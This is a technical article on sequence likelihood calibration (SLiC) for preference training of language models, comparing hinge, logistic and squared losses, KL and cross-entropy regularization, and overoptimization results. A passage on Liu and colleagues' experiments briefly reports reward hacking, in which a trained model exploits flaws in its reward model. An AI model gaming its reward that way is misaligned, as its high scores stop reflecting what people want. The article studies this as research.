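# Hinge loss and cross-entropy regularization in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC)

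## Training on preference pairs and the need to limit drift

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better and one worse. Its loss combines a hinge loss, which widens the gap in likelihood between the two responses until it is large enough, with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps certain target texts likely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a version named SLiC-HF was technically the first modern "direct alignment" algorithm, which learns from preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. SLiC-HF did not catch on, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), released in May 2023, became the usual choice.

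With all such methods, training on preferences moves the model away from where it started, and beyond some distance its responses get worse even though the training metrics keep improving.

### How a language model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

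$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where the model is called a "policy". Because the product of hundreds of token probabilities is very small, practitioners add their logarithms instead. This sum is the sequence log-likelihood, $\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

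A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 and log-likelihood −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.22 = −2.53 nats. A second response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 has probability 0.02 and log-likelihood −3.91. The gap of 1.39 nats means the model is four times as likely to write the first response as the second. Real responses have much lower log-likelihoods because they are longer and every token adds a negative number. A hundred tokens at probability 0.5 each add up to −69 nats.

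### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers train a pretrained model on examples of good responses by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of those examples. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a slightly different synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones.

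A preference pair supplies the missing information by giving a prompt with two responses, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. People also find it easier to compare responses than to grade them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labelers struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Comparisons are still noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs.

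The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The trained model, $\pi_\theta$, begins as the same network and then moves. Two quantities track what happens to a pair. The margin $m$ is the log-likelihood of $y^+$ minus that of $y^-$ under the model in training:

$$m = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

The log-ratio margin $\rho$ subtracts the margin that the reference model already had:

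$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Suppose the two responses above are $y^+$ and $y^-$, their probabilities come from the reference model, and training changes those probabilities to 0.1 and 0.005. The margin grows from 1.39 to 3.00 nats, so $\rho$ is 1.61. At the start of training, $\rho$ is zero for every pair, regardless of its margin.

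### The KL-penalized objective

The standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first turns the pairs into a reward model $r(x, y)$, a network that gives each response a score. It commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize

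$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty on drift, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it depends on which of the two comes first:

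$$\text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\big(\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are two models' probabilities for the responses to one prompt. Reverse KL puts the trained model first, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and forward KL puts the reference model first, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)$.

Reverse KL averages over what the trained model writes, so it is large when the model has taken up responses that the reference model found improbable. Forward KL averages over what the reference model writes, and it is large when the trained model has given up responses that used to be common. A toy prompt with only three possible responses makes the difference visible:

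| Model | Response A | Response B | Response C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, has dropped B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Trained, has taken up C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The RLHF objective uses reverse KL, which is convenient because reinforcement learning already samples from the trained model. For each sampled response, the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which spreads the penalty over the tokens and gives the reward at the end of the response.

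Training penalizes drift because the reward model measures what people want only roughly, and only for the kind of text it was fitted on. The responses in its training comparisons come mostly from the SFT model or something close to it. As the policy moves away from the SFT model, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data, and its errors there can be large. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward text that the reward model scores too highly. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward for continuing passages from books. They expected unconstrained training to produce incoherent text, and relied on the KL term to keep the continuations readable. Stiennon and colleagues also describe the KL term as an entropy bonus, because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer.

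The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized but doesn't fix how much drift occurs. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL.

Lambert reports that a KL penalty toward a reference model is still the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026. But many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. Their rewards often come from checking whether an answer is correct, which leaves the model less to exploit. This fits the explanation above that the need for a penalty depends on how far one can trust the reward.

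### Quality against distance

Overoptimization occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while its true quality falls. As the model's KL divergence from the reference model grows, true quality rises to a peak and then declines.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges. They trained several summarization models against one reward model, varying $\beta$, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization produced summaries that the labelers liked more. With further optimization, the labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

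Human labels are too expensive for mapping the curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, of which 90% went to training smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

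$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy, among other things. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A better proxy has a smaller $b$ relative to $a$, so its peak lies further out.

The same experiments also help in judging substitutes for the KL penalty. At a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the explicit penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also caution against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across different methods. Picking the best of $n$ samples by reward uses very little KL, about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$, while reinforcement learning uses far more for a similar gain. Equal KL also doesn't imply equal harm, because a model can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, or change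 its behavior a great deal through a small, well-aimed shift.

The safe amount of drift also depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyze an idealized model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most $\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$ standard deviations, where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. They recommend letting the budget grow like $\log(pM)$, so 500 times as much preference data justifies only about 6 more nats. In their experiments, which varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain with the smallest proxy fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$) and a straight line in $M$ badly (0.571). Because $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), the slow growth is better established than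 its exact form. These experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a new one.

### Losses that never sample from the model

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model must keep generating responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to avoid it. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, so it is impossible to compute in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between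 two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels and leaves $\beta\rho$. Maximizing the likelihood of the observed preferences then gives the DPO loss for a pair, $-\log \sigma(\beta\rho)$, which requires no reward model and no sampling.

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that other functions of $\beta\rho$ can replace the logistic one. A squared loss gives IPO, and a hinge loss gives what many later papers call SLiC, although it lacks the cross-entropy term of the original.

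All of these losses are offline, meaning that they are computed on a fixed set of pairs rather than on responses sampled from the current model. This makes drift hard to control, because the reverse KL penalty is an average over the trained model's own responses, while an offline loss uses only the likelihoods of responses in the dataset. In the example above, $y^+$ and $y^-$ together had a probability of 0.10 under the reference model. The loss for that pair includes none of the responses that make up the other 90%.

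DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but it only shows that the two problems have the same optimal solution. It doesn't establish how the model behaves before reaching that solution, with finite data and a limited number of steps. Tang and colleagues show that, near the reference model, a smooth offline loss acts partly as a penalty on $\rho^2$, averaged over pairs in the dataset. The gradient of reverse KL has the same form as the gradient of this penalty, except that the average is over the model's own samples. In a toy case built from mixtures of Gaussians, the dataset version has minima far from the reference model, so reducing it need not reduce KL. Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, finds that the formula of Gao and colleagues also fits the win rates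 of DPO and related methods.

An offline method can therefore limit drift in two ways. The first is to use a loss whose gradient on a pair shrinks, vanishes or reverses as the pair's margin grows. This acts directly only on the pairs in the dataset and affects other responses only through shared parameters. The second is to add a term that holds the model to particular texts. Reverse KL is hard to use for this because it needs fresh samples from the model as it changes during training. Forward KL needs samples only from the frozen reference model, which a developer can draw once before training. Minimizing cross-entropy on these samples is the same as minimizing forward KL, because the two differ only by the entropy of the reference model, which training does not change. The original SLiC loss combines both methods, using a hinge on the margin and a cross-entropy term on fixed target texts.

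## The SLiC objective and the two losses that carry its name

SLiC was introduced in 2022 to improve summarization and similar tasks without human preference data. In 2023 Google researchers adapted it to preference pairs, producing the original SLiC loss, which adds a hinge on the plain margin $m$ to a cross-entropy loss on fixed target texts, called the anchor term. Later that year nearly the same team put the reference model inside the hinge and dropped the anchor term. This second loss is also called SLiC, but it can treat the same pair quite differently from the first.

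### Calibration against a reference text

Summarization datasets usually have one human-written summary per document. Fine-tuning makes that summary more likely, but doesn't directly compare two other summaries of the same document. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) argued in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that this is why a fine-tuned model's likelihoods often rank its own outputs badly.

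The problem shows up in beam search, a decoding method that keeps the most likely partial texts at each step and returns the most likely complete one. On a dataset of Reddit stories, widening the beam from 1 to 20 lowered a fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 score, a measure of word overlap with the human summary, from 27.8 to 24.1. A wider beam finds more likely texts, so the summaries should have improved if more likely texts were better.

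Zhao and colleagues added a third training stage after pretraining and fine-tuning:

1. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each prompt in its own training set (15 in the final runs, using beam search).
2. A similarity function scores each candidate against the human-written text.
3. Training continues from the fine-tuned model with a calibration loss, which makes more similar candidates more likely than less similar ones, plus a regularizer with weight $\lambda$.

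All the candidates come from the model as it was before this stage, so the method is offline.

The similarity function compares hidden states, the vectors the model computes for each token. It matches spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens in the two texts by cosine similarity and combines precision and recall into one score. The researchers chose this over ranking candidates by ROUGE because they also used ROUGE for evaluation and didn't want to train directly on an imperfect metric. The choice made little difference. Ranking by ROUGE improved the average score by 3.3% over fine-tuning, and ranking by hidden states improved it by 3.2%.

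The original SLiC paper tests four calibration losses. Below, $s_i$ is the similarity score of candidate $y_i$, $\ell_i$ is its log-likelihood under the model being trained, and $y^+$ is the candidate in a pair with the higher similarity score. The paper writes $\beta$ for the constant called $\delta$ here. That $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty.

| Calibration loss | Formula |
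|---|---|
| Rank | $\max(0,\ \delta - m)$ |
| Margin | $\max(0,\ \delta\,(s_+ - s_-) - m)$ |
| List-wise rank | $\sum_{i<j} \max(0,\ \delta\,(j-i) - \ell_i + \ell_j)$ |
| Expected reward | $-\sum_i s_i\, \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \,/\, \sum_j \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$ |

The rank loss, which SLiC-HF later adopted, is a hinge that is positive while $y^+$ leads by less than $\delta$ nats and zero once the lead reaches $\delta$. In the margin loss, the required lead grows with the difference in similarity. The list-wise loss sorts the candidates from best to worst and requires a larger lead between candidates that are further apart in the ranking. The expected reward loss raises the average similarity of the candidates, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and has no target margin.

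Much of this comes from BRIO, a summarization method that Yixin Liu and colleagues published earlier in 2022. BRIO introduced the list-wise loss in this form and combined it with cross-entropy on the human-written summary. It ranked candidates by external metrics such as ROUGE and divided each log-likelihood by a function of the text's length. SLiC uses the plain sum of token log-probabilities, so the length of a response affects its margin.

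With a 500-million-parameter model on four summarization datasets, the rank loss improved the average ROUGE score over fine-tuning alone by 4.3%, the margin loss by 3.6%, and the list-wise and expected reward losses by 3.5% each. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the order of two candidates matters more than how far apart their similarity scores are, though the gaps between the losses are small.

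The two candidate regularizers were cross-entropy on the human-written text and a token-level KL divergence, which compares the calibrated and fine-tuned models' predictions at each token of that text. They performed about equally well. The final recipe used KL, so the runs behind the paper's main results did not include the cross-entropy term that people now associate with SLiC.

These final runs used a 2-billion-parameter model on eight tasks, with the rank loss and $\delta = 10$. At that setting the hinge reaches zero only when the model is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to write $y^+$ as $y^-$. The researchers tuned only the learning rate for each task and fixed its product with $\lambda$ at $10^{-5}$, so $\lambda$ was 1 where the learning rate was $10^{-5}$ and 10 where it was $10^{-6}$. The calibrated models matched or beat the best published results on all eight tasks.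 In a separate test with the 500-million-parameter model, calibration removed the beam search problem on the Reddit stories, where ROUGE-1 was 30.0 with beams of both 1 and 20.

### Human preferences in place of similarity

Nothing in the rank loss depends on where the ranking comes from. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a human-written text with human preference and used the loss

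$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)}_{\text{hinge on the margin}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{anchor}} \mid x)\big)}_{\text{anchor term}}$$

They set $\delta$ to 1, so the hinge loss reaches zero once $y^+$ is $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as $y^-$. The example pair from the previous section has a margin of 1.39 nats, so its loss is already zero. With the 2022 setting of $\delta = 10$, it would be 8.61. The paper gives no value for $\lambda$, so it is hard to say how strongly the anchor term acted in these experiments.

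The anchor text $y_{\text{anchor}}$ is either the human-written summary from the fine-tuning data or the best-ranked of the model's own candidates. Cross-entropy on this text replaces the KL regularizer used in 2022. Zhao and colleagues say it serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty in RLHF. They prefer cross-entropy because it needs only the model in training, whereas a KL term also needs a separate copy of the SFT weights for comparison.

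SLiC-HF needs less memory during training than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The PPO setup that Stiennon and colleagues used keeps four networks of the same size in memory: the policy, a value network that predicts future reward, the reward model and the SFT model. SLiC-HF keeps only the policy. It also does any sampling and ranking before training, in parallel over the whole dataset.

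There are two ways to get the pairs. SLiC-HF-direct trains directly on the human comparisons. For Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts and summaries, these were the 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected on summaries from several other models. This method needs no sampling and no additional model, but the summaries may be quite unlike what the model being trained would write.

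SLiC-HF-sample-rank instead creates pairs from the SFT model's outputs. It samples eight summaries per post and labels them with a model trained on the human comparisons. This can be a reward model, which scores one summary at a time, or a ranking model, which reads two summaries and picks the better one. The ranking model agreed with held-out human judgments 73.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the reward model. The ranking model compares the eight summaries in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches yields one training pair.

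The table shows the share of posts on which the ranking model preferred a system's summary to the human-written one. The generating model was T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, and the labeling models had 11 billion.

| Training | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 82.9% |
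| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, reward model | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, ranking model | 86.2% |

These three SLiC-HF runs used the human-written summaries as anchor texts. A fourth, with pairs also labeled by the ranking model, used the best of the eight samples and reached 85.5%. Further fine-tuning on the best samples is equivalent to training on that run's anchor term alone, so the increase from 65.4% to 85.5% is roughly the hinge loss's contribution. The figures probably overstate SLiC-HF's advantage, because the model that graded the summaries had also labeled its pairs. Crowd workers agreed with the ordering, however. Comparing four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC-HF 73% of the time, the human-written summary 13%, and the SFT and further fine-tuned models 5% each. The result for SLiC-HF-direct depends on choosing a good checkpoint, since its summaries kept getting longer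 during training.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their models with the 6-billion-parameter PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues. They considered PPO hard to train well, so they used the summaries that the earlier team had released instead of training their own PPO model. Crowd workers preferred SLiC-HF with the ranking model by 66% to 34%, which was statistically significant. With the reward model, the result was 56% to 44%, which was not significant. The T5 model had the same 56% to 44% lead over its 6-billion-parameter counterpart before either had any preference training.

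The comparison was between two complete systems, so it can't show that a hinge loss is better than PPO. The SLiC-HF model was about one-eighth the size, which counts in its favor. It also had a different architecture and wrote longer summaries, at 37 to 38 words against 33. Win rates were similar once the researchers controlled for length. The evidence supports their more modest claim that SLiC-HF is competitive with PPO while being simpler and using less compute.

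### The reference model moves inside the hinge

DPO came out in the same month as SLiC-HF, and its loss depends on the log-ratio margin $\rho$. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, set out to bring the two together. All six authors of SLiC-HF were on this team. They pointed out that DPO is a logistic regression on preference data, and that SLiC is almost a support vector machine, a classifier that uses a hinge loss to separate two classes by a margin. To make SLiC the exact counterpart of DPO, they replaced the plain margin with the log-ratio margin:

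$$\max(0,\ 1 - \beta\rho)$$

This log-ratio hinge reaches zero at $\rho = 1/\beta$. Since $\rho$ is the current margin minus the reference model's margin, the loss is the same, up to a factor of $\beta$, as the original hinge with each pair's target set to the reference model's margin plus $1/\beta$.

If the reference model already favors $y^+$ by 3 nats, the original hinge with $\delta = 1$ starts at zero and contributes no gradient for that pair. The log-ratio hinge starts at 1, because $\rho$ is zero for every pair when training begins, and it increases the margin to $3 + 1/\beta$ nats before it reaches zero.

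Now suppose the reference model assigns $y^-$ a log-likelihood 5 nats higher than that of $y^+$. The gap may only reflect length, since ten extra tokens in $y^+$ with a probability of 0.6 each would lower its log-likelihood by 5.1 nats. The original hinge requires the margin to rise from −5 to 1, a shift of 6 nats, while the log-ratio hinge requires a shift of $1/\beta$, as it does for every other pair.

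| Loss | $y^+$ starts 3 nats ahead | $y^+$ starts 5 nats behind |
|---|---|---|
| Original hinge, $\delta = 1$ | Stays at 3 (shift 0) | Rises to 1 (shift 6) |
| Log-ratio hinge, $\beta = 1$ | Rises to 4 (shift 1) | Rises to −4 (shift 1) |
| Log-ratio hinge, $\beta = 0.1$ | Rises to 13 (shift 10) | Rises to 5 (shift 10) |

The original hinge thus concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only narrowly right. If people tend to prefer longer responses, $y^+$ will be longer in many of those pairs, and the required shift will be largest where the length difference is largest. The log-ratio hinge mostly avoids this, because the reference model's likelihoods contain the same length effect and the subtraction removes it. But it also shifts the likelihoods of pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and it can stop while the order is still wrong. In the case with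 $\beta = 1$, the loss reaches zero while the model is still $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to generate the worse response as the better one.

Each loss suits its purpose. The 2022 paper aimed to make beam search return the best candidate. Beam search ranks candidates by plain likelihood, so the loss had to put those likelihoods in the right order. In DPO's derivation, $\beta\rho$ represents the difference in reward between two responses, so their initial likelihoods are not evidence of their quality.

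### How the anchor term disappeared

The anchor term is separate from the reference model, and a loss could contain both. Liu and colleagues dropped the anchor term after testing the plain hinge on Reddit TL;DR with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500. At each setting, a large language model preferred between 67.3% and 67.8% of the summaries to the human-written ones. The researchers saw no strong gain from the term, and leaving it out brought SLiC closer to DPO. But they picked the checkpoint with the highest win rate in every run, so the test doesn't establish whether the anchor term would have helped a model trained for too long.

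Their experiments therefore include a third variant, the plain hinge with no anchor term, which they label SLiC. It also differs from SLiC-HF in its target margin, which is 20 nats instead of 1 because they set the scale to 0.05 for both hinges.

On summarization, the two hinges performed similarly when the pairs were samples from the SFT model. The plain hinge had a higher win rate under a separately trained "gold" reward model, 80.2% against 76.6% for the log-ratio hinge, while the log-ratio hinge was slightly ahead under the language model judge, 68.5% to 67.3%. Liu and colleagues interpret the plain hinge's high reward and lower judged quality as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model. On a dialogue task, the log-ratio hinge was ahead on both measures, with a win rate of 36.0% under the judge against 30.7% for the plain hinge. When training for summarization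 used the human comparisons directly, the gap under the judge widened, with 66.6% for the log-ratio hinge and 60.5% for the plain one.

This is decent evidence that the reference model helps when there is no anchor term, but weaker evidence about the original loss, which had one. The shared scale also complicates the comparison, because 20 nats is a total margin for the plain hinge but an increase over the starting margin for the log-ratio hinge, so the best setting may differ between them.

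Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, ran a related test with losses other than the hinge, also using a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit TL;DR. With a squared loss, including the reference model gave consistently better summaries than leaving it out. With a logistic loss, both versions did about equally well against the starting model and then collapsed.

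Later theoretical work mostly uses the name SLiC for the log-ratio hinge. Tang and colleagues credit this loss to the SLiC-HF paper and do not discuss the original's supervised part. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* calls the same formula SLiC-HF and does not mention an anchor term. Its measurements of drift and overoptimization "in SLiC" therefore concern the log-ratio hinge.

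Agarwal and colleagues are an exception. Their table of offline methods lists SLiC-HF with a hinge on plain log-likelihoods and a cross-entropy regularizer, and lists DPO and IPO with a reference model and no regularizer. They simplify slightly by describing the cross-entropy as an average over the reference model's responses, whereas SLiC-HF used human-written summaries or the best of several samples.

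| Loss | Hinge acts on | Target (nats) | Regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC, final runs of 2022 | $m$ | 10 | Token-level KL |
| SLiC-HF | $m$ | 1 | Cross-entropy (anchor term) |
| "SLiC" in Liu and colleagues | $m$ | 20 | None |
| "SLiC" in Tang and colleagues and in *Scaling Laws* | $\rho$ | $1/\beta$ | None |

Common software implements the log-ratio version. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, has a `hinge` option in its DPO trainer. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, this option applies the hinge loss of Liu and colleagues to likelihoods normalized by the reference model, and `beta` is the reciprocal of the margin. Hugging Face also uses this loss in an example custom trainer, where the sample code runs the reference model alongside the model being trained. The torchtune library builds on TRL's code, but PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss*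 page names the loss after RSO, Liu and colleagues' method, which avoids confusion with SLiC.

In TRL, a developer can restore part of the original SLiC objective by combining `hinge` with a separate `sft` loss, which is cross-entropy on the preferred response. This adds a regularization term, but the hinge still includes the reference model. TRL's trainer for a method called CPO is closer in structure to the original. Hugging Face describes it as using the trained model's own log-probabilities together with a likelihood loss on the preferred responses.

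Saving memory is also a weaker reason to leave out the reference model than it used to be. The pairs are fixed, so the reference model's log-likelihoods for them never change, and TRL has an option to compute them once before training. The log-ratio hinge then doesn't need a second copy of the weights either.

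## When hinge, logistic and squared losses stop pushing

Each pair's starting point depends on whether the hinge acts on $m$ or on $\rho$, and the shape of the loss determines what happens next. The hinge loss stops pushing once a pair reaches a fixed margin. DPO's logistic loss pushes less as the margin grows but never stops, and IPO's squared loss pulls pairs back when they overshoot its target margin.

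### The push on a pair

Write each loss as $f(\beta\rho)$. A step of gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters in proportion to

$$-\nabla_\theta f(\beta\rho) = \underbrace{-\beta f'(\beta\rho)}_{\text{push}}\ \big(g^+ - g^-\big)$$

Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-likelihoods under the model in training. The reference model is frozen, so its likelihoods drop out of the bracket, which is the same for all three losses. They differ only in the push. A positive push widens the gap between the two responses, and a negative push narrows it. In units of $\beta$, the push is:

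| Loss | Push | $\beta\rho = 0$ | $0.5$ | $2$ | $5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, $\max(0, 1 - \beta\rho)$ | 1 below the target, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$ | $1/(1 + e^{\beta\rho})$ | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Squared, $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ | $2(1 - \beta\rho)$ | 2 | 1 | −2 | −8 |

The original SLiC hinge behaves like the first row, with $m$ in place of $\rho$ and a target of $\delta$ nats. When $m$ is below the target, the push is 1, with no factor of $\beta$.

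The signs in this table matter more than the sizes, because changing the learning rate can compensate for any constant factor. Papers also scale the squared loss differently. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO with the loss $\tau(\rho - 1/(2\tau))^2$. Its target is $1/(2\tau)$, so $\tau$ is half of the $\beta$ used here. Its push at the start is 1 for every $\tau$.

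The hinge has no single derivative at $\beta\rho = 1$, where its slope jumps from $-\beta$ to zero. An optimizer may use any value in between at that point, and software usually uses zero. The choice hardly matters for a single pair, since training moves in finite steps and almost never lands exactly there. But because of the jump, the hinge's full push returns at once if updates from other pairs move a saturated pair back below its target. The push of the squared loss instead shrinks smoothly to zero as a pair approaches the same point.

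*SLIME* (2026) softens the jump by multiplying a hinge on the plain margin by a sigmoid that decreases as the margin grows. The loss is still exactly zero past the hinge's target. If the sigmoid's midpoint is well below that target, most of the push has faded by the time the margin reaches the target.

### What happens past the target

A saturated pair contributes nothing to the gradient, so the hinge loss does not keep the pair's margin from changing. Because all pairs share the model's parameters, updates from other pairs can still push that margin well past its target.

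An example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues can be solved by hand. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model gives equal probability. The dataset has one label for each pair: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. The model has a separate adjustable score for each response. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives both the hinge and squared losses a target log-ratio margin of 1 nat.

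Under the hinge loss, all three pairs push at first. The margin of A over C grows fastest, since every update raises A or lowers C, and it reaches its 1-nat target when the other two margins are only halfway to theirs. The A–C pair then stops pushing, but the other two continue until A leads B and B leads C by 1 nat each. The margin of A over C is the sum of those two margins, so it ends at 2 nats, twice its target. Under the squared loss, the A–C pair pushes back once its margin passes 1 nat, which keeps the other two margins below their targets.

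| Loss | A over B | B over C | A over C | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Squared | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Logistic | No limit | No limit | No limit | Approaches 1 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained on this dataset for 18,000 steps. DPO converged to always choosing A at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the regularization was strong. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more losses. At $\beta = 1$, the hinge loss stayed closer to the reference than the logistic loss did.

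Under the logistic loss, the margin grows without limit, but slowly. Once $\beta\rho$ is large, the push is close to $\beta e^{-\beta\rho}$, and the margin for a single pair increases with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each tenfold increase in steps adds about $2.3/\beta$ nats, or 23 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. The hinge loss instead widens the margin at a constant rate and reaches zero in a fixed number of steps, if nothing else affects the pair.

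### How far away the target is

The log-ratio hinge stops pushing at $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. A shift of 100 nats multiplies the odds of $y^+$ over $y^-$ by about $10^{43}$. The hinge therefore limits the shift only if training lasts long enough to reach the target.

If the margin doesn't reach the hinge's target, the hinge pushes at full strength throughout, at least twice as hard as the logistic loss, whose push starts at $0.5\beta$ and declines as the margin grows. Below its target the hinge is the straight line $1 - \beta\rho$, so it limits the margin no more than any other linear loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, also derives a linear loss, $-\rho/2$, by dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$, subtracting a constant and letting $\beta$ approach zero. This loss has no preferred margin,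 and Kruzhilov's training runs with it were less stable than those with a positive $\beta$.

Lowering $\beta$ also weakens every push, because $\beta$ multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov models this for DPO by supposing that a pair stops moving once its push falls below some tolerance $\kappa$, which stands for gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of training. Solving $\beta/(1 + e^{\beta\rho}) = \kappa$ gives the margin at which DPO effectively stops:

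$$\rho_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\kappa} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\kappa$$

When $\beta$ is $2\kappa$ or less, even the first push is too weak and the model stays where it is. The stopping margin peaks near $\beta = 4.6\kappa$ and then declines. The same rule is simpler for the hinge, whose push is $\beta$ all the way to the target. The pair reaches $1/\beta$ if $\beta$ exceeds $\kappa$, and otherwise doesn't move. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the stopping margins in nats are:

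| $\beta$ | Hinge | Logistic |
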